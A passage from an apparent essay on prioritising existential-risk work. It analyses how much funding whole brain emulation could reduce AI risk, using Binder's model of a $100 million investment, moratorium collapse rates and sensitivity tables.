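Rafferty's cautious estimate of the risk from dictatorships that rely on brain-computer interfaces is 0.85%. If the estimate for AI is 10%, the total is 10.85% if the AI estimate includes none of those dictatorships and 10% if it includes all of them. The difference is trivial for the total, but it matters for an estimate of lock-in alone. If lock-in makes up one percentage point of the AI estimate, adding the full 0.85% raises lock-in from 1% to 1.85%, though the right answer might be 1%.

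A fixed rule would prevent this. Forecasters could agree, for instance, to count a dictatorship under AI if it needed AI to last, and under interfaces only if it needed implants but not AI. Because reading thoughts on a large scale would almost certainly require AI, this rule would leave very little under interfaces. Banning the devices might still prevent many of the catastrophes that the rule assigns to AI, so a low estimate for interfaces wouldn't mean that they were harmless.

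### Why a small share of the risk says little about funding

Suppose emulation has a 1% chance of coming first and would carry no risk if it did. It would add nothing to the total risk, so a ranking of risks would put it last. But if every other route carried a 10% risk, raising emulation's chance to 11% would cut the total by one percentage point.

A project's value depends on how much it changes the risk. For small changes,

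ΔR ≈ (r − b)Δp + pΔr + (1 − p)Δb

The three terms cover changes in the chance p that emulation comes first, in how safe emulation would be, and in the risk on all other routes. If p is small, the weight on the third term, (1 − p), is close to one, so even a slight effect on the risk from other AI can outweigh everything the project does for emulation.

If a project raises p from 1% to 1.5%, with r at 5% and b at 10%, the greater chance of an emulation-first future lowers the total by 0.025 percentage points. If spillover from the project also raises b by 0.03 points, the resulting increase in the total slightly outweighs that reduction. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes this kind of spillover, with useful partial results reaching AI developers long before anyone finishes an emulation. Byrnes replied to the post, in effect, that some projects, such as mapping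 whole brains, would lower b.

Slowing a technology down can also reduce the total risk by less than the technology contributes to it. If emulation has a 1% chance of coming first (p) and the risk is 20% when it does (r), it contributes 0.2 percentage points. Preventing it from coming first would lower the total by only 0.1 points, because another route, with a 10% risk, would come first instead.

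In *The Precipice*, Ord suggests dividing resources among risks in proportion to their share of the total risk, but only if all the risks are equally easy to reduce or nobody knows which are easier. *A critique of The Precipice*, which four readers wrote as an exercise in criticism, objects that he hardly tries to estimate how easy each risk is to reduce. The critique traces the rule to Owen Cotton-Barratt, who stated it as a conjecture. It also argues that some risks clearly differ in how easy they are to reduce, since scientists understand the mechanisms of a pandemic much better than those of an AI catastrophe.

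Another problem with the rule is that it doesn't specify whether to spend emulation's share of the money on speeding emulation up, slowing it down or making it safer. With p at 1% and r at 20%, that share would be about 2%.

### A $100 million investment

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, Binder's 2026 memo, directly estimates the value of one such project. Binder expects AGI to arrive before emulation whatever donors do, so he holds p fixed and asks whether spending $100 million before AGI could make the AGI-first route safer.

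AI that kept improving would outclass emulations, so he considers only futures in which governments halt AI progress after AI becomes capable of building emulations. The money helps if it gets emulations finished just before the moratorium fails.

#### Nine days

Binder expects the entire field's work before AGI to save a few months at most.

| Years until AGI | Total spending on emulation before AGI | Share from the $100 million | Months saved by the whole field | Months saved by the $100 million |
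|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $100 million | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | $250 million | 30% | 1 | 0.3 |
| 10 | $600 million | 15% | 2 | 0.3 |
| 20 | $3 billion | 3% | 3 | 0.1 |

The shares make sense if the $100 million comes on top of the other spending. A longer wait gives researchers more time to find something that AGI wouldn't quickly replace, but it also shrinks one donor's share, and the two effects roughly cancel. Binder uses 0.3 months, or about nine days.

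#### A moratorium that may collapse

To find out how often nine days would matter, Binder assumes that the moratorium has the same chance of collapsing in every month that it lasts. Call this rate h. The probability that the moratorium survives for t months is then e^(−ht). If emulations are ready after T months with the investment and Δ months later without it, the investment makes a difference only if the moratorium collapses in between. The probability of this is

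V = e^(−hT) − e^(−h(T + Δ)) ≈ hΔe^(−hT)

V is small if the moratorium is very stable, since emulations would be finished in time anyway, and small if it is very fragile, since they would be too late either way. To find the peak, differentiate with respect to h. The slope is proportional to (1 − hT), which is zero when h = 1/T. With T at 12 months, the worst-timed moratorium is one that lasts a year on average, and

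V = Δ / (eT) = 0.3 / (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%

Binder then lowers this to 0.3%, because the moratorium is unlikely to have exactly the length that makes the investment most useful. This step is a judgement, and the model itself suggests that it is a little harsh:

| Average length of the moratorium | Chance that nine days make the difference |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.2% |
| 6 months | 0.7% |
| 1 year | 0.9% |
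| 3 years | 0.6% |
| 10 years | 0.2% |

The result is above 0.3% for any average moratorium length between about four months and seven years. Someone who expects a moratorium to last around three years would therefore use 0.6%, which doubles the value of the investment. The calculation assumes a constant rate, but a treaty might be most fragile in its first weeks, before inspectors are in place, or it might weaken as more countries learn how to evade it.

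#### The result

Binder gives a 10% chance that emulations are useful in principle, meaning that copies of trusted people would provide a safety benefit nobody could get more cheaply. If they are, he gives a 10% chance that governments manage to sustain a moratorium. In such a future, he assumes that finishing emulations before the moratorium ends would lower existential risk by ten percentage points, or 1,000 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). The expected benefit is

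0.10 × 0.10 × 1,000 × 0.003 = 0.03 basis points

That is three chances in a million of preventing an existential catastrophe, or 0.3 basis points per billion dollars.

Smaller sums buy more safety per dollar. By the same method, $10 million saves half as much time as $100 million and is worth 0.015 basis points, while $1 billion saves half a month and is worth 0.05. The first $10 million thus buys as much safety as the next $90 million, and the last $900 million of the $1 billion adds only about 0.02 basis points. Binder thinks a $10 million project might be worth funding, but a $1 billion project looks far from worthwhile.

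#### Changing the guesses

Every input is a guess, including the time saved. The 0.9% peak is the only figure that comes from a model, and it depends on the guessed values of 12 months and 0.3 months. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Binder's value | Alternative | Benefit of $100 million, in basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulations are useful in principle | 10% | 50% | 0.15 |
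| Governments sustain a moratorium | 10% | 30% | 0.09 |
| Fall in risk if emulations are ready in time | 10 points | 2 points | 0.006 |
| The time saved makes the difference | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.09 |
| Time saved | 0.3 months | 3 months | About 0.3 |

Using the higher values for usefulness, the moratorium and the chance that the time saved matters gives a benefit of 1.35 basis points, 45 times Binder's figure, and no evidence rules out either estimate.

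Defenders of emulation would disagree most about its usefulness. Binder doubts that a copied person would be more trustworthy than AI, because developers can inspect a language model's inner workings and will have spent far more effort testing it. He adds that a slightly inaccurate upload might be "effectively drunk or insane". Language models have already learned much about human values from human writing, and researchers can interview living people without scanning their brains. He also thinks emulations would add little legitimacy to AI oversight, since biological supervisors could use AI tools.

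Salamon or davidad could answer that a moratorium would be evidence that these methods had failed. Governments would be most likely to halt AI if developers couldn't tell which systems were safe, and that is when a mind of known character would be most valuable. Someone who thinks a moratorium has a 10% chance of happening, and that emulations would have a 40% chance of being useful if it did, would put the chance of both at 4%, four times Binder's 1%. But a halt might also happen for reasons that have little to do with alignment, such as a war or fear of unemployment.

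They could also object that the calculation counts only the value of a finished emulation. A commenter on *Digital people could make AI safer* suggests that the neuroscience might be useful much earlier, for instance through fast brain-computer interfaces that help with alignment. The calculation also gives no value to futures in which AI stalls and emulation comes first, or to anything emulations might contribute after the transition to advanced AI. Binder deliberately leaves out this last benefit, along with any harm emulations might do.

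#### The cost of arriving a day early

Binder separately estimates that the same $100 million would bring AGI forward by 0.8 days, which he calls essentially negligible. But if losing a year of preparation raises existential risk by one percentage point, losing 0.8 days raises it by about 0.22 basis points, roughly seven times the investment's benefit of 0.03 basis points. The investment reduces risk overall only if a lost year raises it by less than about 0.14 percentage points.

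Both the benefit and the 0.8 days are averages over possible futures, in most of which the investment would change nothing. A donor might try to improve the balance by choosing projects that AI developers would find less useful, such as mapping the hypothalamus. But research on update rules, which Binder considers the most valuable early investment though also the least likely to succeed, would probably help AI developers most.
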